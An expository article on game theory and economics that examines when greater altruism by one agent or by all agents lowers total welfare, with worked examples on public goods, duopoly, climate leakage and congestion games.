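# Can a Better-Intentioned Agent Make the Collective Outcome Worse? Preference Change in Games with Several Agents

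## What it means for an agent's preferences to improve, and for the outcome to get worse

In economics and game theory, altruism is a property of an agent's preferences. An altruistic agent gives some weight to what others gain and lose, and will accept a loss to benefit them. Adam Smith discussed altruism in his *Theory of Moral Sentiments*, and Francis Edgeworth quantified it in 1881 with a "coefficient of effective sympathy". Formal economic models followed in the 1970s, as Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) recount in *On pure altruism*. Much of the literature studies where altruism comes from. A smaller part studies how it affects people's material payoffs when each person's choice takes the others' into account. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, shows that two players in identical positions can both end up materially better off when they are selfish than when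 they care mildly about each other. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) calls such cases "altruistic perversity".

For example, suppose two people could look after a village hall. One is skilled and does the repairs quickly and well. The other is clumsy and has so far stayed at home, but comes to care more about the village and starts doing repairs too. If the skilled volunteer carried on as before, this help would improve the hall slightly, by enough to justify the clumsy volunteer's effort. But the skilled volunteer sees that the work is getting done, if not very well, decides that the remaining defects are not worth giving up a Saturday to fix, and stops coming. The hall is now in worse repair and the repairs take more hours than they used to, even though neither person has become more selfish.

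### Payoffs, preferences and welfare

An agent's *material payoff* is what it gains or loses from an outcome, such as money, time or health, regardless of what it cares about. The *preference it acts on* is the objective it maximises when it chooses, which may include other agents' material payoffs. For a selfish agent, this objective is just its own material payoff. *Total welfare*, written W, is the sum of all agents' material payoffs, and an outcome gets worse when W falls.

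W leaves out the pleasure that altruists take in other people's good fortune. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) describes a more altruistic player as one who derives more utility from the other's material well-being. If n agents all put weight r on one another's payoffs, their utilities sum to (1 + (n − 1)r) times W. When W is positive, raising r would increase this sum even if nobody acted differently. Someone who thinks the pleasure of caring about others is a real benefit may want to count it anyway, and will find fewer cases of harm.

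Summing payoffs also requires a common unit, as an example from Dziewulski and Woźny shows. Suppose a helper gains 1 from an option that the other person dislikes. The other person's loss is 1/2 on one numerical scale and 2 on another. Both scales rank the two options the same way, but a helper who adds the other person's payoff to its own takes the option on the first scale and refuses it on the second. A weight on other people's payoffs therefore has no meaning until the units are fixed, and most of the models avoid this problem by measuring payoffs in money, time or offspring.

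The standard prediction of what agents will do together is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no agent can do better, by its own preference, by changing only its own choice. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. W is 2 there, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation.

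### The altruism weight

The usual way to make "cares more about others" precise is to let an agent maximise

own material payoff + r × (sum of the others' material payoffs).

The number r is the *altruism weight*. At 0 the agent is selfish, at 1 it counts everyone equally, and below 0 it is spiteful and will accept a lower payoff to harm others. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses the same form for two players, with a separate weight for each, and rules out spite. Milchtaich uses one weight for the whole group and allows any value up to 1.

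In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player with r = 0.5 who faces a defector values cooperating at 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and defecting at 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so it cooperates. Facing a cooperator, it values cooperating at 4.5 and defecting at 5, so it defects. It cooperates with a cooperator only when r exceeds 2/3.

Other papers express the same idea with different formulas that are easy to confuse. Milchtaich also uses (1 − r) times own payoff plus r times *total* welfare, which is the expression above rearranged, since the total includes the agent's own payoff. If the second term covers only the others' payoffs, r has to be converted. A third convention adds a share of the total to the agent's own payoff.

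| Objective as the author writes it | Altruism weight r | r when the author's number is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| own + r × others' | r | 0.5 |
| (1 − r) × own + r × total | r | 0.5 |
| (1 − α) × own + α × others' | α/(1 − α) | 1 |
| own + α × total | α/(1 + α) | 1/3 |

The conversion in the third row comes from dividing the whole objective by 1 − α, which doesn't change the agent's choices. In that convention, an α of one half is already full impartiality, and a higher α means the agent cares more about others than about itself.

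"Better preferences" could also be defined in other ways. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* distinguishes altruists, who care about the payoffs that the players' actual strategies produce, from moral agents, who consider what they themselves would get if the other player imitated their strategy. Dziewulski and Woźny define altruism without weights, so that one person is more altruistic than another if the person affected always prefers the first one's choices. Both ideas are useful, but most of the theorems on when altruism backfires are about r. In those theorems, an agent's preferences improve as r rises towards 1, where the agent is already maximising W.

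### One agent, all agents, or the payoffs themselves

The statement "people became more altruistic and things got worse" can describe quite different events. In the village hall, there was a *one-sided change*, in which one agent's preference changed and the other's did not. Raising Milchtaich's r, which belongs to a group, is a *joint change*. It means comparing one society with another in which everybody cares more and to the same degree. Milchtaich says his model is unsuited to studying how one individual's attitude affects that individual's own success.

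Results about a change in one agent's preferences do not carry over to a change in everyone's. Milchtaich compares his findings on competing firms with earlier work by Koçkesen and colleagues, and notes that under certain conditions a single spiteful firm is likely to do better than its selfish rival, while two spiteful firms earn no more than two selfish ones. It would therefore be a mistake to recommend spite to the whole industry because it helped one firm, or to recommend altruism to everyone, or advise against it, because of how it worked in one agent.

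Taxes, payments or rules can also change the payoffs from outside while leaving preferences alone. The algebra may be the same as for a change in preferences. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) defines the altruism level of a game (the last row of the table) through the smallest share of social welfare that each player would have to be offered for a best possible outcome to become an equilibrium. The paper also treats this level as a measure of the incentive a selfish person needs to cooperate. Similarly, Milchtaich observes that an owner with stock in two competing firms might actually earn the "altruistic" payoff of each. However, somebody has to fund a payment, and an agent that already cares about others will react to it differently from a selfish one.

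### When everyone else stays put

When one agent chooses and the actions of all the others stay fixed, greater altruism (a higher r) never lowers W, as long as r does not exceed 1.

In Milchtaich's example, helping lowers the actor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, b. The actor helps when r is greater than c/b. If c is 2 and b is 5, the threshold is 0.4. In the biological theory of kin selection, r is the degree of relatedness, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings, so here a full sibling helps and a half-sibling does not. Raising r changes the outcome only if r crosses the threshold, in which case W rises by b − c = 3.

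The general proof takes a few lines. Let r and s be two weights with r < s ≤ 1. Write h for the agent's own material payoff. Suppose the agent chooses action *a* when its weight is r and action *b* when its weight is s, against the same actions by everyone else. Since *a* is the best choice at weight r,

(1 − r) h(a) + r W(a) ≥ (1 − r) h(b) + r W(b).

Since *b* is the best choice at weight s,

(1 − s) h(b) + s W(b) ≥ (1 − s) h(a) + s W(a).

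Multiply the first inequality by (1 − s) and the second by (1 − r). Neither factor is negative, so both inequalities survive. Now add them. The terms in h are the same on both sides and cancel, and what remains simplifies to

(s − r) (W(b) − W(a)) ≥ 0.

Because s is larger than r, W(b) is at least as large as W(a). This holds for any actions, even if the payoffs are not smooth or r starts out negative.

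The first inequality also implies that if r is at least 0 and W(b) ≥ W(a), then h(b) ≤ h(a). In that case, the agent's own material payoff stays the same or falls, and the others gain at least as much as the agent loses.

The upper limit on s is essential. An agent with a weight of 2 will give up 10 to bring others 6, because it values the 6 at 12. This lowers W by 4, even if no other agent acts.

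The same weighting by (1 − s) and (1 − r) appears in Milchtaich's proof for two players whose altruism changes together. He assumes that a player's gain from switching actions does not depend on what the other player does, as when each decides separately whether to help the other. Under that assumption, a joint increase in altruism cannot lower the social payoff either. He calls such interactions non-strategic and says the simple, reassuring answer about altruism holds only for them.

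### Where the harm has to come from

The fixed-actions result assumes that the agent is right about consequences. A neighbour who is convinced that a useless remedy works will press it on people harder the more he cares about them. Where outcomes are uncertain, the proof holds with expected payoffs in place of actual ones if the agent's probabilities are correct, though the actual outcome can still be worse. Dziewulski and Woźny likewise assume that the person choosing knows the other's preferences. In games, agents also need beliefs about one another. Hashidate lets players in a Prisoner's Dilemma hold different and possibly mistaken beliefs about each other's altruism, and finds that cooperation depends on those beliefs rather than on the altruism itself.

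The proof also requires that the others not respond. Both inequalities compare *a* and *b* with the others' actions held fixed. If the others adjust once the agent switches to *b*, the resulting W belongs to a combination of actions that appears in neither inequality, so the proof doesn't cover it. Dziewulski and Woźny build this restriction into their framework, where the chooser affects the other person but the other person never affects the chooser. They leave two-sided interaction to future work.

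So if an agent has correct beliefs, its weight rises to no more than 1, and W still falls, then either another agent's action changed or the agent's objective included something other than material payoffs.

The skilled volunteer who goes home is the simplest example of how another agent can respond. When several agents become altruistic at once, they can also fail to coordinate because each guesses wrongly what the others will do. Corts (2006), in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, uses a simple game to show that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish agents would not have. He also shows that agents who care somewhat about others, but more about themselves, can end up with lower total welfare than selfish agents even without coordination problems.

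Altruism can also leave an agent unable to make credible threats. Parents who cannot bear to see a grown child go short cannot credibly threaten to withhold money, and a child who knows this may save less. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. *The Limits to Altruism* (Povey, 2018) lists it, along with punishment in games that unfold over time, among the topics that bear on whether imperfect altruism might be socially optimal.

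Finally, the rules may have been designed for agents with other preferences. For example, a road toll equal to the cost of the delay that each driver imposes on everyone else makes a selfish driver act as if r were 1. A driver with an altruism weight of 0.5 who pays the same toll counts the delay one and a half times, and will cancel a trip worth 12 to spare others a loss of 10. The toll and the driver's altruism together cause the same overshoot beyond 1 as before, though neither would cause it alone.

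### Whose payoffs count

W is a sum over some set of agents, and the choice of set can change whether the outcome counts as better or worse. In Milchtaich's leading example, two firms compete in a market, and the social payoff is their combined revenue. If their altruism weight rises to 1, the duopoly effectively becomes a monopoly and profits go up. Altruism improves the outcome by that measure, but it leaves the customers, whom the measure omits, worse off.

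In a simpler market, the price is 12 minus total output and there are no production costs. Two selfish firms make 4 units each, so the price is 4 and together they earn 32. Their customers also gain 32, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. If each firm comes to value the other's profit as its own, total output drops from 8 to 6 and the price rises to 6. The firms now earn 36 together, and the customers' gain shrinks to 18. W therefore rises by 4 if it includes only the firms, but falls by 10 if it includes the customers too.

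This happens even if the rival does not respond. If one firm's output stays at 4 and only the other firm is converted, the converted firm cuts its output to 2. Total output is again 6, with the same price and the same loss to customers. The fixed-actions result holds as stated for the two firms, but it does not rule out losses for people whose payoffs the altruist leaves out of its objective.

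## When one agent becomes more altruistic and the others respond

In the village hall case, the skilled volunteer went home once the clumsy one started helping. A made-up numerical example with two agents and a shared good shows the same kind of loss.

### A cheap supplier and an expensive one

Two agents share a private road, and G is the amount of maintenance it gets. Each agent gets 2 + ln G from the road, where ln is the natural logarithm. One more unit of maintenance is worth 1/G to each of them, so it is worth less the more there already is. Agent 1 pays 1.2 for each unit it supplies and agent 2 pays 1. If they supply x₁ and x₂, then G = x₁ + x₂ and

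W = 4 + 2 ln G − 1.2x₁ − x₂.

When both agents are selfish, agent 1 wants more maintenance until 1/G = 1.2, which gives G = 0.83, and agent 2 wants more until 1/G = 1, which gives G = 1. These are their targets for the total. In equilibrium the total can't be below either target, because the agent with that target would add more. It also can't be above the target of an agent that supplies something, because that agent would cut back. So when the targets differ, the only equilibrium is for the agent with the higher target to supply that whole amount and the other to supply nothing. Here agent 2 supplies 1 unit, agent 1 supplies none, and W = 4 + 0 − 1 = 3.

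Suppose only agent 1 becomes more altruistic, with r = 0.25. It counts its own benefit in full and a quarter of agent 2's, so it wants more maintenance until 1.25/G = 1.2. This raises its target to 1.04, while agent 2's is still 1. Agent 1 therefore supplies all 1.04 units, agent 2 stops contributing, and W = 4 + 0.08 − 1.25 = 2.83.

If both agents have a weight of 0.25, agent 2 wants more until 1.25/G = 1, so its target is 1.25. Agent 1's target is still 1.04, so agent 2 supplies all 1.25 units and W is 3.20. The highest possible W is 3.39, which requires agent 2, the cheaper supplier, to supply every unit until 2/G = 1, at G = 2. Two agents with r = 1 would reach this outcome by themselves.

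| Preferences | Agent 1 supplies | Agent 2 supplies | Agent 1's material payoff | Agent 2's material payoff | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Only agent 1 at r = 0.25 | 1.04 | 0 | 0.79 | 2.04 | 2.83 |
| Both at r = 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.22 | 0.97 | 3.20 |
| Both at r = 1 (the optimum) | 0 | 2 | 2.69 | 0.69 | 3.39 |

If agent 2 had kept supplying 1 unit, agent 1 would have added only 0.04 units and W would have risen to 3.03, in line with the fixed-actions result. Instead, agent 1 replaces a whole unit of agent 2's work at an extra cost of 0.2. The additional 0.04 units add a net benefit of only 0.03, so W falls by 0.17.

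Agent 1 is worse off even by its new preference. Its own payoff plus a quarter of agent 2's fell from 2.25 before the change to 1.30 after it. But once agent 2 has stopped, agent 1 can't do better by stopping too, because the road would then get no maintenance.

The effect also depends on the size of the change in r. Below a weight of 0.2, agent 1's target stays under 1 and the outcome doesn't change. Just above 0.2, agent 1 takes over and W drops to 2.80. W then recovers as agent 1 supplies more, passing 3 again at a weight of about 0.72 and reaching 3.02 at a weight of 1. One completely impartial agent therefore produces a lower W here than two mildly altruistic ones.

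### The condition for a small change

On the private road, agent 2 goes from doing all the work to doing none. If both agents are active and each adjusts smoothly, a general condition determines whether a small change in one agent's preferences raises or lowers W.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the two agents' actions, and suppose for now that more of either action helps the other agent. (For pollution, the action would be the amount avoided.) The *marginal social value* of agent 1's action, W₁, is the change in W when agent 1 does one unit more and agent 2's action doesn't change. W₂ is defined the same way for agent 2's action. The *reaction slope* s is the change in agent 2's action when agent 1 does one unit more.

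When r rises, agent 1 wants to do more because its action helps agent 2. At a stable equilibrium, where the agents have incentives to return after small joint departures, x₁ ends up higher. With two agents, stability requires the product of their reaction slopes to be below 1. The final rise in x₁ is the increase agent 1 would choose if agent 2's action stayed fixed, divided by 1 minus this product, so it is positive. At an unstable equilibrium, the same rise in r could lower x₁.

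Agent 2's preference has not changed, so it reacts as it would to any other increase in x₁. For each unit that agent 1 ends up adding, agent 2's action changes by s units, and W changes by

W₁ + s × W₂.

W₁ is positive as long as agent 1's weight is below 1. At the action agent 1 prefers, one more unit would cost it exactly r times what agent 2 would gain. The net social gain is therefore (1 − r) times agent 2's gain. Dividing the expression above by W₁ shows that a small increase in agent 1's altruism lowers W exactly when

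s × (W₂ / W₁) < −1.

In an invented example where both agents supply the shared good, agent 1 has benefit 4G and cost x₁², and agent 2 has benefit 14G − 1.5G² and cost x₂²/2. If both are selfish, each supplies 2 units. One more unit is then worth 4 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2. Each agent's marginal benefit equals its marginal cost, so the marginal social value of its action is what the other agent gains, which gives W₁ = 2 and W₂ = 4. Agent 2 cuts back by 0.75 units for every unit that agent 1 adds, so the left-hand side of the condition is −0.75 × 4/2 = −1.5, and W falls. If agent 1's weight rises to 0.25, agent 1 supplies 2.23 units and agent 2 supplies 1.83. W falls from 42 to 41.7 even though the total supply rises slightly, from 4 to 4.06.

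The same arithmetic explains the private road. At the selfish equilibrium, one more unit is worth 2 to the pair, so W₁ is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 and W₂ is 2 − 1 = 1. Agent 2 withdraws one unit for each unit that agent 1 supplies, which gives −1 × 1/0.8 = −1.25. The outcome jumps instead of moving gradually because, at a weight of exactly 0.2, the two agents' targets coincide and any division of the work is an equilibrium.

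If the two agents are identical and start with the same preferences and actions, W₁ equals W₂ and both reaction slopes are the same. Stability then keeps s above −1, so a small one-sided increase in altruism raises W. Such an increase can lower W only if the agents differ, such as in their costs, their benefits or how altruistic they already are. The result is different when both agents' altruism changes by the same amount, because both agents' reactions then shift at once.

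### How much withdrawal does it take?

Hahn and Ritz (2014), in *Optimal Altruism in Public Good Provision*, study two players, such as countries, that contribute to a public good. Their main example is climate policy, where a government may count the benefits of emission cuts to the whole world, not just to its own citizens. Their players use the altruism weight r, and each player's costs rise more steeply the more it contributes. When one player contributes more, the other contributes less. Hahn and Ritz call the rate of this reduction the *leakage rate*, which is the reaction slope without its minus sign.

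Hahn and Ritz find that a small commitment to altruism, by which one player acts more altruistically than before, is more likely to lower welfare when the leakage rate is high and the altruist has an above-average marginal benefit from the good. By the condition above, if both players start out selfish, W falls when the leakage rate times the altruist's marginal benefit exceeds the other player's marginal benefit. Since the leakage rate in this model is below 1, this can happen only if the altruist has the higher marginal benefit. A selfish country with more to gain has already taken up more expensive measures, so its additional cuts cost more than the other country's cuts that they displace. Hahn and Ritz add that more altruistic behaviour can raise such a player's own altruistic objective only if its altruism weight exceeds the leakage rate.

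Hahn and Ritz write in their abstract that more altruistic behaviour "often" reduces welfare. How often depends on the rate of carbon leakage and on how much the countries' marginal benefits differ. In the studies they cite, estimates of leakage from rich countries' climate policies typically lie between 5% and 40%, with many below 20%. At 20%, a small step away from selfishness would lower W only if the altruistic country's marginal benefit were more than five times the other's. At 40%, it would have to be more than two and a half times as large. Countries do differ that much in size, but a step by one of two similar countries would raise W. Most of the estimates come from simulations of the world economy, not from observing how governments react to one another. Estimates for single industries such as cement and steel are often above 50%.

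As an agent's altruistic weight approaches 1, W₁ shrinks towards zero, because the agent has already taken nearly every opportunity to do good with the others' actions held fixed. Even a weak response from the others can then outweigh the remaining direct gain. If both players have the same marginal benefit and the other player is selfish, the condition reduces to r > 1 − leakage rate. With a constant leakage rate of 0.4, W rises until the altruist's weight reaches 0.6 and falls after that. Hahn and Ritz explain that a player who wants to maximise global welfare loses almost no welfare directly by contributing slightly less than would be best if the other player's effort were fixed, while the increase this induces in the other player's effort is a real gain.

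### Substitutes and complements

Actions are *strategic substitutes* if one agent doing more makes the others want to do less, and *strategic complements* if it makes them want to do more. The terms come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985). A parent's and a child's work on the child's homework are substitutes if the child does less when the parent does more, a case Hahn and Ritz mention. Practising for a duet is a complement if each musician gains more from practising when the other plays well.

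When both actions help others, W₁ and W₂ are positive, so the condition for harm can hold only if s is negative, meaning that the actions are substitutes. Harm also requires either that the other agent withdraws more than one unit for each unit added, or that the units withdrawn are worth more than the units added.

In standard models of shared goods, the first possibility doesn't arise. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, derives the reaction slope for countries that cut emissions. If B″ is the rate at which the responding country's marginal benefit changes as total cuts grow, and C″ is the rate at which its marginal cost changes as its own cuts grow, the slope is

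B″ / (C″ − B″).

Marginal benefits fall, so B″ is negative, and marginal costs rise, so C″ is positive. The slope therefore lies between −1 and 0. When other countries cut more, a country gains less from its own last cut, so it cuts less. Cutting less also lowers its marginal cost, so it offsets only part of the others' increase. Total emissions still fall, and W can fall only if the displaced cuts are more valuable per unit than the new ones.

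Substitutes alone are not enough for altruism to make the collective outcome worse. In the two-firm market from the previous section, selfish firms make 4 units each and earn 32 together. If one firm gives its rival's profit a weight of 0.5, it cuts its output to 2.4 and the rival expands to 4.8. Their joint profit still rises to 34.56, because the rival replaces only half of the cut and a unit has the same effect on joint profit whichever firm makes it. The altruistic firm's own profit falls from 16 to 11.52. Customers also pay more, which the joint profit figure again leaves out.

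With complements, the other agents respond in the same direction as the original change. If W₁ and W₂ are both 2 and s is 0.5, each unit that agent 1 adds raises W by 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) analysed a broad class of games with complements and any number of agents, in which the lowest and highest equilibria both rise when one agent's incentive to act rises. If every action also helps the others and no weight exceeds 1, all the adjustments in a small, smooth change add to W. A larger change may move the agents to a different equilibrium, which raises a coordination problem that this argument doesn't cover.

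The positive effect on others is essential. Suppose a mountain rescue team comes to care more about climbers and keeps more people on call. Climbers respond by attempting more dangerous routes. The two actions are complements, but the climbers' extra risk-taking puts the rescuers at risk, so W₂ is negative. If this harm is large enough, W falls.

Other agents' responses can also change sign when actions carry information. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied a country that cuts emissions more than its narrow self-interest warrants. In Brandt's account of the model, the country gets an extra benefit from each unit it cuts, the other country cuts less in response, and the attempt to set a good example backfires. Hahn and Ritz report that Hoel also found cases in which such a commitment lowers global welfare.

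Brandt then assumes that countries are uncertain about the cost of cutting emissions. If costs are similar everywhere and one country has learned that they are low, a large cut reveals this to the others, who then cut more too, although nobody's preferences have changed. But the country that moves first is likely to be the one that expects the strongest response, so it will probably be disappointed. If costs in different countries are unrelated, a country would rather have the others believe that its own costs are high, because they would then cut more.

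### When the response cancels the change

In models of private giving, the responses can cancel a change completely. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, considers people who divide their incomes between private goods and gifts to one public good. Suppose Ann and Ben both give to a library, and someone takes 10 from Ann's income and hands it to Ben. Ann gives 10 less and Ben gives 10 more, so the library receives the same total and both consume exactly what they did before. This holds even if Ben would ordinarily donate a much larger share of extra income than Ann would.

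The proof adds up people's budgets. Anyone who gives a positive amount values the last dollar spent on private goods as much as the last dollar given, and this condition determines their private consumption once prices and the total amount of the public good are known. Total private spending therefore depends only on prices and the amount of the public good. Total income minus private spending must equal total spending on the public good. This equation contains total income but no individual incomes, so the distribution of income makes no difference.

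Several assumptions are needed:

- There is only one privately funded public good.
- Everyone takes the others' gifts as given and cares only about the total.
- Everyone whose income changes was already giving.
- Nobody loses more income than they were giving.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) extended this result in *On the private provision of public goods*. They showed that under weak assumptions there is exactly one equilibrium, and that a small redistribution among givers leaves total giving unchanged. A larger redistribution can change who gives, and then the total changes too.

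By the same logic, private gifts fall dollar for dollar if a government taxes people who are already giving and donates the money. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, describe a giver's preferred total as depending on a single number, the giver's own income plus everyone else's gifts. Suppose the government taxes Ann 10 and gives that 10 to the library. Her income falls by 10 and the gifts from others rise by 10, so the sum is unchanged. She still wants the same total, so she cuts her own gift by 10.

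Others respond differently when an altruist gives more out of her own pocket. If Ann gives 10 more because she has come to care more, Ben's income is unchanged but the library has 10 more from others, so he is in the same position as if he had become 10 richer. If he would normally give 3 of an additional 10 to the library and spend 7 on himself, he cuts his gift by 7, and the library ends up with 3 more. Ben would cut his gift by the full 10 only if he wanted to spend all of any additional income on himself, as agent 2 does on the private road.

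Even a complete withdrawal isn't harmful in itself. In Warr's model everyone buys the public good at the same price, so the total cost is the same whether Ann or Ben pays for a unit. The private road example ended in a loss because the withdrawal was complete and the replacement was also more expensive.

Real givers probably respond less than these models predict. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that if people care only about the total, the fraction who give should shrink towards zero as the economy grows, which is not what happens with charity. Bernheim (1986) also found that this assumption has untenable implications. A common alternative is that people also get a "warm glow" from their own gift. Someone else's gift doesn't replace that feeling, so people cut back less when others give more.

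In the laboratory experiment *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, unexpected transfers of income within a group left the total contribution unchanged, as Warr predicted, but individual participants tended to adjust by less than the theory predicts. The response can also be larger than the standard models predict. Barbieri and Malueg show that when people don't know private facts about one another, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. In the last case, the public good shrinks.

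### The theory of second best

The harm from a one-sided change is an example of a general result in economics, Lipsey and Lancaster's (1956) *theory of second best*. An ideal outcome has to satisfy several conditions. If one of them cannot be satisfied, satisfying the others is in general no longer desirable, even where that is possible. A *distortion* is a failure of one of these conditions, so removing one distortion while others remain can lower welfare.

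With two agents who both help each other, the ideal outcome requires that no further gain in W is available from either agent's action, so W₁ and W₂ should both be zero. (An agent that should do nothing at all, such as the expensive supplier, is an exception.) A selfish agent stops too early and leaves its marginal social value above zero. Making agent 1 fully altruistic removes its distortion and sets W₁ to zero. But if agent 2 stays selfish and cuts back in response, the best achievable level of x₁ is where

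W₁ = −s × W₂.

If s is −0.4 and W₂ is 5, agent 1 should stop when another unit from it would still be worth 2 if agent 2's action stayed fixed. At that point, the loss from agent 2's withdrawal cancels the direct gain from another unit, and beyond it the loss is larger than the gain.

Distortions can also offset each other without any strategic response, as when a single seller's restriction of output holds down pollution. Suppose that in the same market, where the price is 12 minus output and production costs nothing, each unit causes pollution that costs the neighbours 6. A selfish seller makes 6 units, which happens to be the best amount because the last unit is worth 6 to a customer and costs the neighbours 6. The seller and customers together gain 54, the neighbours lose 36, and W is 18. If the seller comes to value its customers' gains as much as its own profit, but still ignores the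 neighbours, it makes 12 units and gives them away. The seller and customers together then gain 72, but the neighbours lose 72, so W falls to 0.

*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* argues that, under realistic assumptions, there is no general presumption in favour of any specific policy, including leaving distortions alone. Whether we want to keep agent 1 selfish or make it altruistic, we therefore need to know how strongly agent 2 will respond and how much each agent's action is worth to the other.

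## When all agents become more altruistic together

A rise in one agent's altruism can lower W because another agent, whose work is worth more, responds by doing less. If everyone's altruism rises equally, that other agent also has a new reason to do more. An invented example contains both effects. Two agents choose amounts x₁ and x₂, and their material payoffs are

h₁ = 3x₁ − x₁² − x₁x₂ + 4x₂

h₂ = 3x₂ − x₂² − x₁x₂ + 2x₁.

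The terms 4x₂ and 2x₁ represent the help each agent gives the other, and agent 2's help is worth more. The x₁x₂ terms make the actions substitutes, so a selfish agent cuts back by half a unit for every unit the other adds. The table gives the rounded equilibrium for each combination of weights.

| Altruism weights | x₁ | x₂ | Agent 1's material payoff | Agent 2's material payoff | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
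| Both 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 |
| Only agent 1 at 0.3 | 1.22 | 0.89 | 4.64 | 3.23 | 7.88 |
| Only agent 2 at 0.3 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 7.11 | 2.44 | 9.56 |
| Both at 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.61 | 6.92 | 2.53 | 9.45 |

When both agents are selfish, one more unit of work from agent 1 adds 1 to W and one more unit from agent 2 adds 3, if the other agent's action stays fixed. If only agent 1 becomes altruistic, its extra work displaces some of agent 2's more valuable work, and W falls. If both become altruistic, W rises by 1.45, and agent 1 does less work than when both were selfish. Agent 1's altruism still lowers W by 0.10 compared with the case where only agent 2 changes, but the gain from agent 2's altruism is much larger.

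### Why the gains tend to outweigh the losses

Milchtaich derives a formula for the effect of an equal rise in r that holds for any number of agents, provided each action is a single number and the equilibrium moves smoothly. Write aᵢ for what one more unit of agent i's action adds to its own material payoff, and Wᵢ, as before, for what it adds to W. An agent with weight r stops where

(1 − r)aᵢ + rWᵢ = 0.

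Suppose r rises slightly and no agent has changed its action yet. The left-hand side then grows at the rate Wᵢ − aᵢ. The equation gives aᵢ = −rWᵢ/(1 − r), so this rate equals Wᵢ/(1 − r). Because all agents have the same r, each agent's extra incentive is proportional to the marginal social value of its action. In the example, agent 2's extra incentive is three times as strong as agent 1's.

The agents then adjust until their marginal incentives are back at zero. Let yᵢ′ be the rate at which agent i's equilibrium action changes with r, and let Hᵢⱼ be the rate at which agent i's marginal incentive changes when agent j does more. The adjustments have to cancel the extra incentive, so for each agent i

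Wᵢ/(1 − r) + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼyⱼ′ = 0.

Multiply this equation by yᵢ′ and add up over all agents. The products Wᵢyᵢ′ add up to the change in W, which leaves

dW/dr = −(1 − r) y′ᵀHy′.

Here H is the matrix of all the Hᵢⱼ, which are second derivatives of the agents' altruistic objectives, and y′ᵀHy′ stands for the sum of yᵢ′Hᵢⱼyⱼ′ over all pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself. H is *negative definite* if this sum is below zero for every nonzero movement y′. So if H is negative definite and the equilibrium moves, W rises.

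In the example, with both agents selfish, H has −2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so it is negative definite. Agent 1's action changes at a rate of −1/3 and agent 2's at a rate of 5/3, so the sum is −4.67 and W rises by 4.67 per unit of r. Agent 1's change of preference contributes −0.33 of this and agent 2's contributes 5. The total must be positive when H is negative definite, but either part can be negative.

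### Which kind of stability matters

Under Milchtaich's condition, that H is negative definite, any small joint departure from the equilibrium gives the agents incentives that on balance point back towards it. He calls this *static stability* because it doesn't depend on how fast or in what order people adjust. By his theorem for agents in different positions, as r rises, W rises along a path of stable equilibria and falls along a path of "definitely unstable" ones, from which every small departure creates incentives to go further. The 2012 article prints these two directions in reverse, which contradicts its own formula. *Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2020) restates the theorem correctly.

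Static stability is stricter than the previous section's condition that the product of two agents' reaction slopes be below 1. When both diagonal entries of H are negative, that condition amounts to H₁₁H₂₂ > H₁₂H₂₁. A negative definite H requires H₁₁H₂₂ to exceed the square of the average of H₁₂ and H₂₁, and that square is at least as large as H₁₂H₂₁. Milchtaich gives a matrix that meets only the weaker condition, with −2 and 3 in its top row and 0 and −1 in its bottom row. Agents who each adjust in the direction of their own incentives still return to an equilibrium with this matrix after a small disturbance.

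An equal rise in altruism can lower W at an equilibrium of this kind. For an invented example with the same matrix, suppose agent 2 drops an amount x₂ of litter in a shared yard and agent 1 does an amount x₁ of cleaning. Their payoffs are

h₁ = 20 − 11x₂ + 3x₁x₂ − x₁²

h₂ = 2x₂ − x₂²/2 + 3x₁.

If both agents are selfish, agent 2 drops 2 units of litter, agent 1 does 3 units of cleaning, and W is 18. At this point, one unit less of litter would be worth 2 to agent 1, but it would also lead agent 1 to do 1.5 fewer units of cleaning. Each of those units is worth 3 to agent 2, who likes a clean yard.

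If both weights rise to 0.1, litter falls to 1.72, cleaning falls to 2.73 and W falls to 17.86. Agent 1's new concern for agent 2 makes it clean more, but the reduction in litter makes it clean less, and the second effect is larger. If both weights rise to 0.2, agent 2 stops littering and W rises to 20.81, so only a small joint increase in altruism does harm here.

Some games always pass the stronger test. Milchtaich's *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* considers shippers who can divide their freight among several routes, where the cost of using each road rises linearly with its traffic. For each r below 1, there is only one equilibrium and it is stable, so an equal rise in altruism never increases total cost. In his example, three shippers each send one unit. When they are selfish, they put a tenth of their freight on long routes and the total cost is 9.69. As r rises to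 1/3, they move that tenth to the short routes and the cost falls to 9, the lowest possible. Raising r further has no effect.

### Agents in identical positions

In a symmetric game, all players have the same options and the same payoffs from them, and Milchtaich compares equilibria in which they all make the same choice. To see how he defines stability, suppose two players are both using strategy y and switch one after the other to a nearby strategy x. Each switch changes the payoff of the player who makes it. Strategy y is *stable* if these two changes add up to a loss for every nearby x, and *definitely unstable* if they add up to a gain for every nearby x. With more players, the movers' payoff changes must be negative on average for y to be stable and positive on average for it to be definitely unstable.

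An equilibrium need not be stable in this sense, because it rules out a gain only for the player who switches first. After that switch, the second player might gain more than the first lost.

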